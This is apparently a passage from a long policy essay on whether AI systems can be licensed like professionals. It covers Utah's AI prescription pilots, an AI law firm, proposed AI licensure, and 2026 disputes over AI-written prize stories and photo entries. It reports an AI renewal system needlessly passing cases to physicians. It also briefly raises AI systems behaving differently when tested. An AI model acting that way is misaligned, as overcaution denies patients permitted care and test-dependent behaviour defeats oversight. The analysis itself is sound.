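Most professions require supervised practice. American doctors train in hospitals as residents, and solicitors in England and Wales need two years of legal work experience. An AI system could also practise under supervision, and its supervisors could keep a complete record of its decisions, which is impossible with a trainee. But the record is evidence only about the version they supervised. If the maker later changes the model, it may treat patients differently under the same name.

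Licensing bodies also check applicants' character by asking about convictions and past dishonesty, which they use to predict how applicants will behave unsupervised. An AI system has no such past, but testers can put it in thousands of situations where lying would be the easy way to finish a task. The results might be better evidence than a clean criminal record, provided the system behaves the same way when it is not being tested. A regulator can also investigate the people who own and run the company behind the system.

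Professionals owe their clients duties such as loyalty and confidentiality. Engineers can build a system that keeps secrets, but the law does not treat software as a person, so a client whose secrets leak has to sue the company behind it. Some duties would need rewriting. For example, a solicitor generally may not act for both sides of a dispute, but the same AI model could easily be advising both through different firms. Insurance is simpler because the software's maker can buy a policy to cover claims the software cannot pay.

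A licence also gives the regulator somebody to discipline. Switching off an AI system protects the public as well as striking off a doctor does, but the threat of it does less to encourage care. A doctor knows that serious misconduct could end a career she trained ten years for, and that she could not start again under a new name. The maker of an AI system could lose revenue, but its owners can close the company and open another.

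### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its GPT-4 model had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to test new lawyers, and that this put it around the top 10% of candidates. Eric Martínez, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, checked the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He found that the percentile depended heavily on the comparator:

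| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates in Illinois in February | about 90th percentile | – |
| Candidates in Illinois in July | below the 69th | about 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, so the same score ranks higher among them. The last row is the most relevant to a licence, because clients choose among lawyers who passed. Martínez also reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems with how researchers had marked the essays, so even the 298 is doubtful.

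The score was still a comfortable pass, as states set the mark at around 260 to 270. The larger problem is that a pass is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. Somebody who can answer 200 multiple-choice questions on American law has usually spent three years at law school and can almost certainly tell a real case from one they have made up, so examiners don't need to test for that. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT may have been running an older model than GPT-4, but the episode shows that a system can write fluently about law and still lack an ability that no examiner would think to check in a human.

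Models have improved greatly since then. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 earned grades from B to A+ on eight final exams at the University of Maryland's law school, and o3 is now far behind the best models. Several systems got full marks at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, so a leading model would very likely beat most newly qualified lawyers on the bar exam. A regulator that relied on the exam would admit nearly every serious AI applicant and learn little about which ones were safe.

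### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for up to a year, with possible extensions, while officials study how its AI system performs at work. The office's first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

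A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks a prescription database for a newer dose, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. The charge is $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The list of about 190 drugs it can renew includes antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The state later removed butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug.

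Utah did not license Doctronic's AI. It promised not to enforce its law against unlicensed practice when the AI renews a prescription for a listed drug under the agreed conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that an agreement does "not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession". The state can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, but would normally need grounds and a hearing to take away a doctor's licence.

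The *FAQ* also assures patients that a licensed clinician is still responsible for their care, and that the standards for those clinicians "are untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement. Each renewal carries a Doctronic physician's name, but the state agreed not to discipline a physician who was only the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient or another health worker. Striking somebody off for a decision they never saw would be harsh, but if nobody can be struck off, the name on the prescription adds little accountability. An injured patient can still sue, and the *FAQ* says that companies must insure themselves against claims or buy malpractice cover that includes AI.

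Under the original agreement, a physician would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would check every renewal after it was issued, and later they would check a monthly sample of 5 to 10%. The state has since tightened the first step by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance.

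Results from the first five months appear in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| AI's decision | Requests | Physician's view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 appropriate, 65 needed more information |
| Pass to a physician | 280 | 193 appropriate, 87 overcautious |

A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician accepted it, the agreement rate rises from 91% to 97%. This method favours the AI, because the second physician did not review the 655 renewals that the first approved and might have questioned some of them. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, although the state has started an independent review.

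The cases where the system was too cautious are less worrying. Utah calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic hopes to tune the system to approve more renewals. This makes sense for patients who were turned away needlessly, but the existing results would be weaker evidence about the retuned version.

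A high agreement rate is also compatible with rare, dangerous mistakes. Suppose the AI makes one in every 1,000 renewals. The chance that at least one appears among *n* renewals is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that physicians see at least one mistake of the kind they are there to catch is 22% for 250 renewals and 71% for 1,250, so the first phase could easily end without their seeing any. The phase is better at finding common faults, such as failing to ask about a recent blood test.

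According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, no one had reported a serious safety incident about three months into the pilot, but the state had no robust evidence of benefits either. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician had to approve every renewal, so these results are only indirect evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

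### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had heard about it only after the launch. It argued that every refill requires clinical judgement, since the dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. It also argued that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years.

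The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was still reviewing every decision, that other medical experts had vetted the plan, and that the board's role was advisory. These were good points about the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about what would happen once physicians stopped approving each renewal. The state has since set up a working group with the board and now shows it new proposals.

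Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the AI with. The board compared it with a physician who reassesses the patient each time. Doctronic, in its proposal, compared it with ordinary practice, in which it says clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. An AI that asks eight sets of questions might be worse than that physician and better than ordinary practice. Some patients get neither kind of care. Mello (2026) explains in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that many people cannot easily reach or afford a prescriber, and that doctors who renew by email are often doing unpaid work. Utah could settle part of the disagreement by having independent physicians review both AI renewals and ordinary human ones without knowing which are which.

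### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah let an AI issue new prescriptions, not just renewals, for the first time. Nolla Health's app diagnoses mild and moderate acne from facial photographs and the patient's answers to questions, then chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It costs from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Children, pregnant or breastfeeding patients and people with severe acne cannot use the app, and the AI may not prescribe pills.

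ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week. The state's *FAQ* describes stricter early supervision, in which two independent physicians approve each prescription. The company cannot advance until they agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed none of the warning signs that should stop it. The *FAQ* also describes monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions in the last stage.

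The difference matters because the AI can fail to reach a required agreement rate, whereas a fixed number of patients only sets a schedule. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations. That is encouraging, but with a short list of mild treatments, a fairly crude system might also agree with doctors most of the time. For comparison, the company would need to report how often two dermatologists agree with each other.

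Nolla's AI has a larger legal role than Doctronic's, because it diagnoses, but its mistakes will usually do less harm. The wrong acne cream may irritate the skin or do nothing, while wrongly renewing a blood thinner can kill. One hundred patients would be far too few to test an AI's renewals of a drug like that, since a one-in-1,000 mistake has only about a 10% chance of appearing, but that number is more defensible for acne. The most serious risk is probably a patient who should not be using the app, such as a pregnant woman whose pregnancy will not show in a photograph of her face.

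Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the app is a medical device that needs approval from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether federal law allows only humans to prescribe. Utah says its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority, which is true, but a company still cannot tell from this whether it is breaking federal law.

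### Licensing the firm

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that provides its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, starting with a reminder letter that costs £2. The firm holds the authorisation, and named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces. The firm must carry the same kind of insurance as other law firms. The system needs the client's approval before each step and may not suggest case law, because there is a particular risk that AI will make up cases.

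In this arrangement, the solicitors provide what the software lacks. They have passed the character checks and owe the duties, and the regulator can strike them off. Utah, by contrast, agreed not to strike off a physician who merely lends a name. The arrangement also needs no new law.

The weakness is that cheap automated work leaves little time for supervision. At £200 an hour, £2 pays for 36 seconds of a solicitor's time, which is too short to read a reminder letter carefully. Philip Young, the firm's co-founder, began by checking all its output and planned to move to samples. Under sampling, a supervising solicitor is responsible for letters they have never seen. Partners in large firms already take this responsibility for junior staff, but they can get to know a junior's habits, and a junior's mistakes do not appear in thousands of letters on the same day.

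### Licensing the system

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill before the US Congress, would go much further. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved it. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, note that no human would need to sign the prescription. The bill would remove a legal barrier without setting training or supervision requirements for prescribing systems. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

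Bressman and colleagues propose to fill that gap with a licence modelled on a clinician's. An AI would take "national board examinations" for each task, then serve a supervised "residency" in an accredited health system. Its licence would specify which tasks it could do, for which patients and with how much independence. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, regulators would repeat the tests every year and could put a system on probation, demand a patch or revoke its licence, with each action listed in a public database. Supervising clinicians and hospitals would be liable for high-risk work, and developers would become liable as their systems gained independence.

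Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar scheme in April 2026, which a new federal office would run. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI would have to match the median human score on all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination before starting supervised work in a clinic. The AI would need a new licence every year or two.

The examination is the least useful part of this scheme. Martínez shows how much a percentile depends on who else took the test, and leading models would score above a human median anyway. The supervised period is much more useful because it can reveal mistakes with real patients and records. Bergman thinks risk arises more from the setting where a system is used than from the underlying model. A hospital with incomplete records might get bad results from an AI that worked well elsewhere.

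The best reason to license AI systems is that the system makes the decision, and a physician's licence is poor evidence of how well software works when the physician did not build it and seldom checks it. A licence with a defined scope would also let a clinic that has lost its doctors use an AI without pretending that a distant physician supervises it. Another advantage is that a regulator that finds a fault can have it corrected in every copy at once.

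Every copy of an AI system shares its faults, so a bad update can harm patients across a whole country before anyone notices. Michelle Mello, who wrote about the Utah pilot, warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. An annual retest would miss an update made a week later, so a licence should apply to one version and require new testing after any substantial change. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial on the proposal by Bressman and colleagues, notes the difficulty of identifying who is responsible and of finding regulators with enough expertise. Identifying who is responsible is a serious problem when one company builds a model, a second adapts it and a third sells it to a hospital.

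For these reasons it would be sensible to approve the system's competence for a particular task while a firm or professional holds the licence, with its duties and penalties. Utah is considering something closer to a full licence. The state's *Healthcare AI* slides list "physician licensure" for AI as one of four long-term possibilities, with a state-monitored "digital residency", and mention about 40 new pilot proposals.

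Other states have focused more on AI systems that pose as professionals. California forbids AI products to use terms that imply a health-care licence, and Oregon reserves nursing titles for humans. These laws protect patients from deception but do not restrict what work an AI may do, so Doctronic's system could comply with both and still renew prescriptions. Illinois went further in 2025 and barred AI from providing therapy, regardless of what title it uses.

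### Whether licences protect the public or the profession

Economists have long suspected that professions use licences to keep out competitors. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman argued that American doctors used licensing to control entry to their profession and keep their incomes high. A clear example reached the US Supreme Court in 2015. Dentists in North Carolina had lost business to cheaper teeth-whitening shops, and the state's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, ordered the shops to stop. Most of the complaints that led to the orders were about price, and few mentioned harm to customers. The court ruled that a board controlled by people in the trade is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it.

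The Utah medical board's members are doctors and physician assistants, whose colleagues could lose work to $4 AI prescription renewals. That is a reason to examine their argument closely, but it doesn't make them wrong, and they know more about drug interactions than most officials do. Doctors often aren't paid for renewals, so many would be glad to lose them. New diagnoses bring in more money, so professional self-interest is a likelier motive for opposing AI there.

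The conflict of interest remains even if another body makes the decision. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that his department "draws and redraws" the legal lines between professions "all the time". But his office also has a duty to foster innovation, and a successful pilot reflects well on it.

Applicants for a licence ordinarily bear the burden of proof, and this is easier to justify here than it was for Blake Leeper's blades, because a mistake can harm patients. The profession should still be consistent. The PGA Tour's claim that walking was essential to golf was weakened because the Tour allowed carts in some of its events. A medical board that insists on a fresh assessment for every prescription an AI renews would be more convincing if it required the same of doctors who renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient.

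## Two literary prizes of 2026: how accusations of AI writing were judged

A literary prize can launch a career, because publishers and readers take it as evidence that the winner can write. A mistaken award is still less dangerous than a mistaken medical licence. In 2026 critics accused the winners of two international short story prizes, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe, of writing their stories with AI. Both men denied it. The organisers let both awards stand, relying largely on *provenance records*, which are the drafts, timestamps, notes and correspondence that show how somebody made a work.

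### "The Serpent in the Grove"

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is free to enter and takes unpublished stories by citizens of Commonwealth countries. Readers choose a longlist of 200 without knowing who wrote the stories. A panel then picks a shortlist of about 25, five regional winners and one overall winner, as the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) explains. The prize received 7,806 entries in 2026. Nazir won the Caribbean region with "The Serpent in the Grove", about a rum-drinking farmer who comes across an enchanted grove. Granta, a British literary magazine, published it with the other regional winners on 12 May.

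Soon afterwards Nabeel Qureshi, a writer and researcher, pointed to passages he thought were typical of ChatGPT, Scroll.in reported. In New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026), the critic whose post began the dispute lists signs of AI writing, such as sentences built as "not X but Y" and similes that make little sense ("The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink"). Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, ran the story through the detector Pangram, which labelled it 100% AI-written, according to Literary Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was very likely written by AI*.

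The stylistic signs justified further investigation, but little more. Language models learned the "not X but Y" construction from human writers, who also wrote bad similes before computers existed.

The Foundation's first response was weak. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, its director-general, Razmi Farook (2026), said on 19 May that all the shortlisted writers had personally stated that they had not used AI. Farook added that the Foundation had "confirmed this" after further consultation. The New Statesman's critic reasonably asked how it could have confirmed this. Three days later Farook promised a full review.

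The rules were also unclear about what they forbade. According to Farook, entrants had to confirm that a story was their own original work. That plainly excludes a story written by a chatbot, but writers could honestly disagree about whether it excludes asking a chatbot to suggest an image or tidy a paragraph. Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* urged the prize to adopt an explicit policy on AI.

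Granta had no say in choosing the winners, but it tried to check the story by asking Anthropic's chatbot Claude whether AI had written it. Claude answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", though a few oddly specific passages might be human work. Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), was cautious, saying that "perhaps we never will know" and that the accusations might themselves reflect AI bias. She was right to be cautious, because Claude's answer means little unless somebody knows how often it gives the same answer about stories that people wrote.

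On 22 June Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that, after a month-long review, the Foundation was satisfied that none of the five regional winners had used AI to write their stories. It had interviewed the winners about how they worked, examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. On 30 June it named Nazir the overall winner (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026).

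The Foundation did not use a detector in the review, although Farook accepted that detectors can be useful indicators. It cited concerns about consent and ownership when handling unpublished work. Those concerns are a good reason not to upload thousands of private manuscripts, but they hardly applied to the five winning stories, which had been public on Granta's website since May.

Granta changed its editorial policy and stopped publishing the prize's winners. The Foundation postponed the opening of the 2027 prize until January to review its entry rules.

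### "The Blue Fighter"

The Caine Prize for African Writing, worth £10,000, has different entry conditions. Under its *How to Enter*, a publisher must submit the story and must already have published it. Kundizeza won in October 2026 with "The Blue Fighter", which The Shallow Tales Review had published in 2025. The story is about a father who leaves his job and spends the family's money on exotic fish while Zimbabwe's economy collapses.

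On Sunday 11 October, about a week after the award, The Atlantic published an article by the journalist Vauhini Vara suggesting that AI had written the story. Pangram had flagged the whole story except a quotation from another writer's poem. The prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, had heard of the allegation only the Friday before. She told the BBC that the magazine should have investigated further before "tainting this winner" (*Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story*, 2026).

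Vara had also put earlier Caine winners through Pangram, which labelled all of them human. It gave the same label to a 2021 story by Kundizeza, whose tone she thought so different from that of "The Blue Fighter" that another person might have written it. She also noticed many metaphors and "X but Y" sentences in "The Blue Fighter".

The earlier winners are the best of this evidence because they are literary stories by African writers, which most studies of detectors do not cover. But the sample is small, at 25 stories by The Atlantic's later count. A detector that wrongly flagged one such story in 20 would still have a 28% chance of flagging none of them (0.95²⁵). Older published stories may also be easy for Pangram to classify correctly, if it was trained on similar texts as examples of human writing.

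Kundizeza's 2021 story is weaker evidence because it compares him with his earlier self, much as a chess investigator uses a player's old rating, and people improve. Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, reported Kundizeza's reply that writers do not work from "a single fixed template".

The Caine Prize's interim director led a month-long review, which included interviews with Kundizeza, the judges and the Shallow Tales Review. An independent digital forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts, the information that a file stores about its own history. The Caine Prize's *Press* page gives the findings, dated 11 November:

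- Kundizeza had made four separate Word documents before submitting the final version.
- They represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing.
- He had worked on the story from April to June 2025, and had corresponded at length with the poet whose work inspired it.
- The review found no evidence that he had used generative AI to produce it.

The trustees confirmed the award and said they considered the matter closed. Kundizeza told the Associated Press that he was "relieved" and that the allegations had been unnecessary (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

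The Atlantic defended its article to NPR, saying that when one of the most accurate detectors flags nearly all of a winning story and none of the previous winners, the public has an interest in knowing (*A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026). That may justify investigating, but two days is very little time for a prize to collect drafts and interview people. Kundizeza says some readers still believe the Pangram score, and a published accusation is as hard to take back here as it was in chess.

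### Who had to prove what

Neither organisation named a standard of proof when it announced its decision. The Commonwealth Foundation found that the winners had not used AI to write their stories, while the Caine Prize found only that there was no evidence Kundizeza had done so. The Caine Prize's more modest wording is easier to defend, because even a full set of drafts cannot show that a writer never consulted a chatbot.

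The writers had to supply most of the evidence. This is fair, since nobody else has their notebooks and files, but they should not have to prove their innocence. If a writer cooperates and the evidence still leaves real doubt, the writer should keep the prize. If a writer refuses without good reason to discuss the work or show any drafts, the organisers could hold that against them, as a sports tribunal can when an athlete refuses a reasonable test.

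Organisers who take back a prize are publicly accusing the winner of cheating, so "more likely than not" seems too low a standard. Anti-doping panels and chess officials have to reach "comfortable satisfaction", and prize organisers could adopt the same standard. A lower standard might be enough to keep a book off a longlist that hasn't been announced, because the public wouldn't learn of the suspicion, though the writer should still get a chance to answer it. The Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, had already announced its longlist in September when the organisers investigated the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien and dropped his book. He also denied using AI.

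Each short story prize ran its own investigation. A finding against the winner would have embarrassed the judges and staff, and the Foundation had defended its writers before its review began. The Caine Prize reduced this conflict of interest by hiring an outsider to examine the files. It also published some figures, whereas the Foundation mostly described the kinds of evidence it had seen. Either could have published an independent examiner's report without exposing private drafts.

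The Caine Prize said that detectors alone are not a reliable basis for determining authorship. That is true, but it does not explain why Pangram flagged the story. It may have been a false positive. If journalists scan enough human-written prize-winning stories, even an accurate detector will flag a few, and those are the ones they will write about.

### What drafts can show

A sequence of drafts can show that a story developed over weeks, through cuts, corrections and abandoned ideas, whereas a chatbot could have produced it in a minute. An interviewer can also ask about the changes, and a writer who made them can usually explain, for example, why a character disappeared between the second draft and the third.

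Kundizeza's record was stronger because his drafts dated from the spring of 2025, a year before the Commonwealth scandal, when few writers expected to have to prove that a story was theirs and so had little reason to fake a record. His correspondence with the poet also helps. A person can change the date on a file by resetting a computer's clock, but it is much harder to alter messages that someone else has kept.

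The 27-hour figure is limited evidence. The prize accepts entries of 3,000 to 10,000 words, so 27 hours works out to about 110 to 370 finished words an hour, a believable pace for careful fiction. But if the figure comes from Word's editing timer, it may include time when the document was open and nobody was typing.

Drafts also do not prove that a writer worked without a chatbot. Somebody could slowly retype a chatbot's story, adding a few false starts, or write every sentence themselves from a plot the chatbot supplied. A personal source for the story is not proof either. Kundizeza drew on his father, an accountant who gave up his job to grow tomatoes, and the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize* quotes Nazir on the families affected by alcohol whom he observed as a child. Such memories explain where a subject came from, but a writer can also describe them to a chatbot.

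How much weight drafts deserve therefore depends on what share of honest writers have them and what share of cheats could produce them. Suppose an investigator initially thinks a writer is equally likely to be honest or a cheat, and that 30% of cheats could produce convincing drafts. The table shows how the investigator's view should change.

| Honest writers who keep drafts | Chance the writer is honest, with drafts | Chance the writer is honest, without drafts |
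|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 13% |
| 60% | 67% | 36% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% |

These percentages are invented, but they illustrate the risk to an honest writer who has no drafts. An investigator who assumes that nearly everyone keeps drafts will see missing drafts as damning, but they mean much less if many honest writers save over a single file, or write by hand and throw the paper away. Nobody seems to know how many fiction writers keep drafts, and the share probably varies with age, habit and equipment. Many Commonwealth finalists are early in their careers, and some may write on a phone or a shared computer.

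A writer without drafts might have other evidence, such as an email to a friend, comments from a workshop or an editor's queries. As with students, a missing draft should not count against entrants who were never told to keep one. Even if the Caine Prize told entrants to keep drafts, it would need to make allowances, because it accepts stories that writers may have finished years earlier.

### The Caine Prize's policy for 2027

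The Caine Prize opened its 2027 competition on 23 November with an AI Use Policy. Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) summarises the terms. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Text generated by AI | Ineligible, even after a person edits or rewrites it |
| Stories translated by AI | Ineligible |
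| Spelling and grammar tools | Allowed |
| Declaration | Publishers must make one for every story they submit |
| AI detectors | The writer must consent before a scan |

The prize's announcement also introduces a declaration from every shortlisted writer, guidance for judges on raising concerns, and a published process for handling future cases.

The ban on rewritten AI text closes a loophole, but it is very hard to enforce, because enough rewriting removes whatever a detector or a reader might notice. Allowing grammar tools will also cause arguments, because many of them now offer to rephrase whole sentences, and a writer who accepts 200 suggestions may have let AI write a good part of the story. The Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival avoids this problem by forbidding the use of tools based on language models to "generate, edit, revise, summarize, or otherwise assist", as Global Voices'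 *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports. But a writer could break that rule by accident if a word processor's spelling checker uses one.

The translation rule makes sense for a literary prize because the wording is much of what the judges assess, unlike in AtCoder's programming contests. The rule is hardest on writers who work in African languages and cannot afford a translator. The Commonwealth prize instead accepts stories in 12 languages besides English and arranges translations of the best ones.

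Honest writers learn from a declaration what is allowed, and organisers can more easily act against someone who lied, because they no longer have to argue about what "original work" means. Declarations do not detect lies, however, and many applicants to the American master's programme apparently made false ones. The shortlisted writer's declaration is more useful than the publisher's, since a magazine editor rarely knows how a contributor wrote a story.

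The consent rule respects writers' control over their work, but it protects them less than it appears to. Caine stories are already in print or online, so any journalist can scan one without asking, as Vara did. Organisers who do not scan may learn of a problem only after others have found it. The rule also works only if the organisers are clear about what a refusal means. A cheat will refuse if refusing has no consequences, but counting a refusal against the writer means the consent is not really voluntary.

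### Accusations of bias

Many African and Caribbean writers saw these cases as part of a pattern. NPR reported that all the authors accused in 2026's prize scandals were nonwhite. Wakatama called the bias racism, and the Zimbabwean writer Joe Ruzvidzo called it "literary stop-and-frisk", after the American police practice of searching people in the street. Kundizeza said that AI is known to be biased against African writers.

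This charge is weakest against the detector itself. The study that critics usually cite tested older products in 2023, and later research has mostly found no such bias in Pangram, so Wakatama was wrong to call it "not yet tested". But the later studies mainly concern people writing in a second language. A Trinidadian or Zimbabwean novelist may have spoken English since childhood, with a vocabulary and rhythm that the studies did not sample.

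Ruzvidzo's comparison is about whose work gets scanned, and that complaint can be right even if the detector is perfect. If journalists scan African and Caribbean winners' work more often than that of American and British winners, African and Caribbean writers can be overrepresented among those caught. A journalist could test this by scanning work by the recent winners of 50 prizes from several continents and publishing how many the detector flagged in each group, without naming anyone.

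Human readers can be biased as well. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, ML Kejera (2026), a former Commonwealth shortlistee, objects that critics treated stereotypes about African life as evidence that AI had written "The Blue Fighter". Kejera also objects to others' view that Nazir won because the Commonwealth prize rewards a postcolonial formula that any bot could follow. Kejera reread every winning story since 2012 and found shared concerns but no formula. The winners included stories about a woman chasing a demon away from her newborn and a bird that takes human form, and one story told backwards. Even if some stories use stereotypes, human authors have used them for centuries.

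Nazir had critics in the Caribbean too, so the dispute was not simply between Western critics and Caribbean writers. The Trinidadian novelist Kevin Jared Hosein pointed out that Nazir had admitted using AI to modify his author photograph, and asked why he would stop there. The photograph is poor evidence about the story, since plenty of people retouch their photographs but write their own prose.

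### Whether prizes should use detectors

The New Statesman's critic wants prizes to run software such as Pangram on candidates and have human experts investigate anything it flags. Wakatama's position overlaps with this, since she told the BBC that she objected to a detector as the "final arbiter", not to using AI to check entries. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, also warns against accusing anyone based on a detector alone.

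If every Commonwealth entrant were honest and the detector were wrong 0.3% of the time, scanning all 7,806 entries would wrongly flag about 23 people, while scanning only the longlist of 200 would wrongly flag fewer than one a year on average. With so few to check, the organisers would have time to look at a flagged writer's drafts in private before announcing anything. Scanning everyone on the longlist would also answer Ruzvidzo's complaint, because nobody would be choosing which writers to check. Entrants could consent on the entry form, and the organisers could forbid the detector's maker by contract from keeping the stories.

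Organisers who cannot prove a breach could also lift the ban and judge only the text. This would suit readers who do not care how a story was written. But the Commonwealth Foundation says that it wants to support emerging writers, and a chatbot is not one. Lifting the ban could also bring in more submissions than the prize can handle, since entry is free and people read every story. With help from willing friends, someone could use a chatbot to submit a thousand passable stories in a weekend.

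## Photography and film awards: how much AI use disqualifies a work

Nearly all photographs are altered before a judge sees them. Phones sharpen and brighten pictures automatically, and photographers have always cropped and retouched. A contest that wants to limit AI therefore has to decide when an aid turns the entry into a different kind of work. Fstoppers' *Is Banning AI in Photo Contests Consistent?* (2026) points out that many contests ban AI without distinguishing noise reduction, which cleans up what the camera recorded, from generative fill, which adds something new.

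In 2023, Boris Eldagsen won first place in a creative category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated image, then declined the prize, according to PetaPixel's *Photo Contests are Woefully Unprepared for AI* (2023). This is the simplest kind of case, because organisers can exclude a picture made without a camera by requiring entries to be photographs. Two disputes in 2026 were harder because the entrant may have started with a real photograph or recording.

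### A ram at the Maryland State Fair

In most classes of the Maryland State Fair's photography contest, entrants may remove red eye, crop, adjust the angle and use the sharpen button once. Maryland State Fair's *Section H* (2026) describes its Photoshop policy as "Less is more", except in "embellishment classes", where entrants may "go hog wild". A special contest called Neon Lights is marked "May be embellished". The photography rules do not mention AI.

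Guy Alston's "The R.A.M." won Neon Lights, and its $11 first prize, at the Maryland State Fair. *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest* (Bensimon, 2026) describes the picture as an AI-altered photo. Photographers objected after someone posted it on Reddit. In *An open letter to the Board of Directors* (Wriston, 2026), a Baltimore photographer said the picture seemed to come from a text prompt and broke the contest's own rules. He asked the fair to take back the prize, ban AI-generated images and make entrants attest that they had used a camera. The fair responded to the backlash with new rules on generative AI.

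If the picture began as Alston's own photograph, he does not appear to have broken any rule. Someone told to go hog wild in Photoshop could reasonably use its AI tools. If there was no photograph, Wriston has a better case, although the rules never explicitly require entrants to use a camera. The closest they come is in the class for vintage pictures, where they allow exhibitors to enter photographs they did not take. This implies that exhibitors in other classes must have taken theirs.

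Wriston called the winner a cheater, which this evidence doesn't justify. He was troubled that anyone would cheat for $11, but the tiny prize is also a reason to think the entrant believed the class allowed generated pictures. The judges had little reason to ask how the winner made the picture, because their criteria were composition, print quality, centre of interest, a strong image and presentation, and a generated picture can do well on all five.

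The Ohio State Fair's poster contest had similar trouble that summer. An AI-generated design with misnumbered racing pigs beat 37 others and won $1,000 without breaking any rule, according to Axios' *Why the Ohio State Fair AI poster struck a nerve* (2026).

### Nikon's winning cilia

Nikon's Small World in Motion, a contest for videos taken through a microscope, forbade AI-generated videos and let Nikon ask for the original recording, as the geneticist Pleasantine Mill explained in *Please sign and share* (2026). First prize was $3,000.

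The 2026 winner was Ning Xu, an optical engineer at Tsinghua University. According to its caption, his video showed the airway of a child with primary ciliary dyskinesia, a rare disease in which cilia, the tiny hairs that clear mucus from the lungs, do not beat properly. Robert Hirst, who has diagnosed the disease for 20 years, said publicly that these cilia looked nothing like a patient's. Another researcher complained that structures in the video "pop in and out of existence". Ian Donovan, a doctoral student, said the source image appeared to carry a watermark from an AI generator, according to TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (2026).

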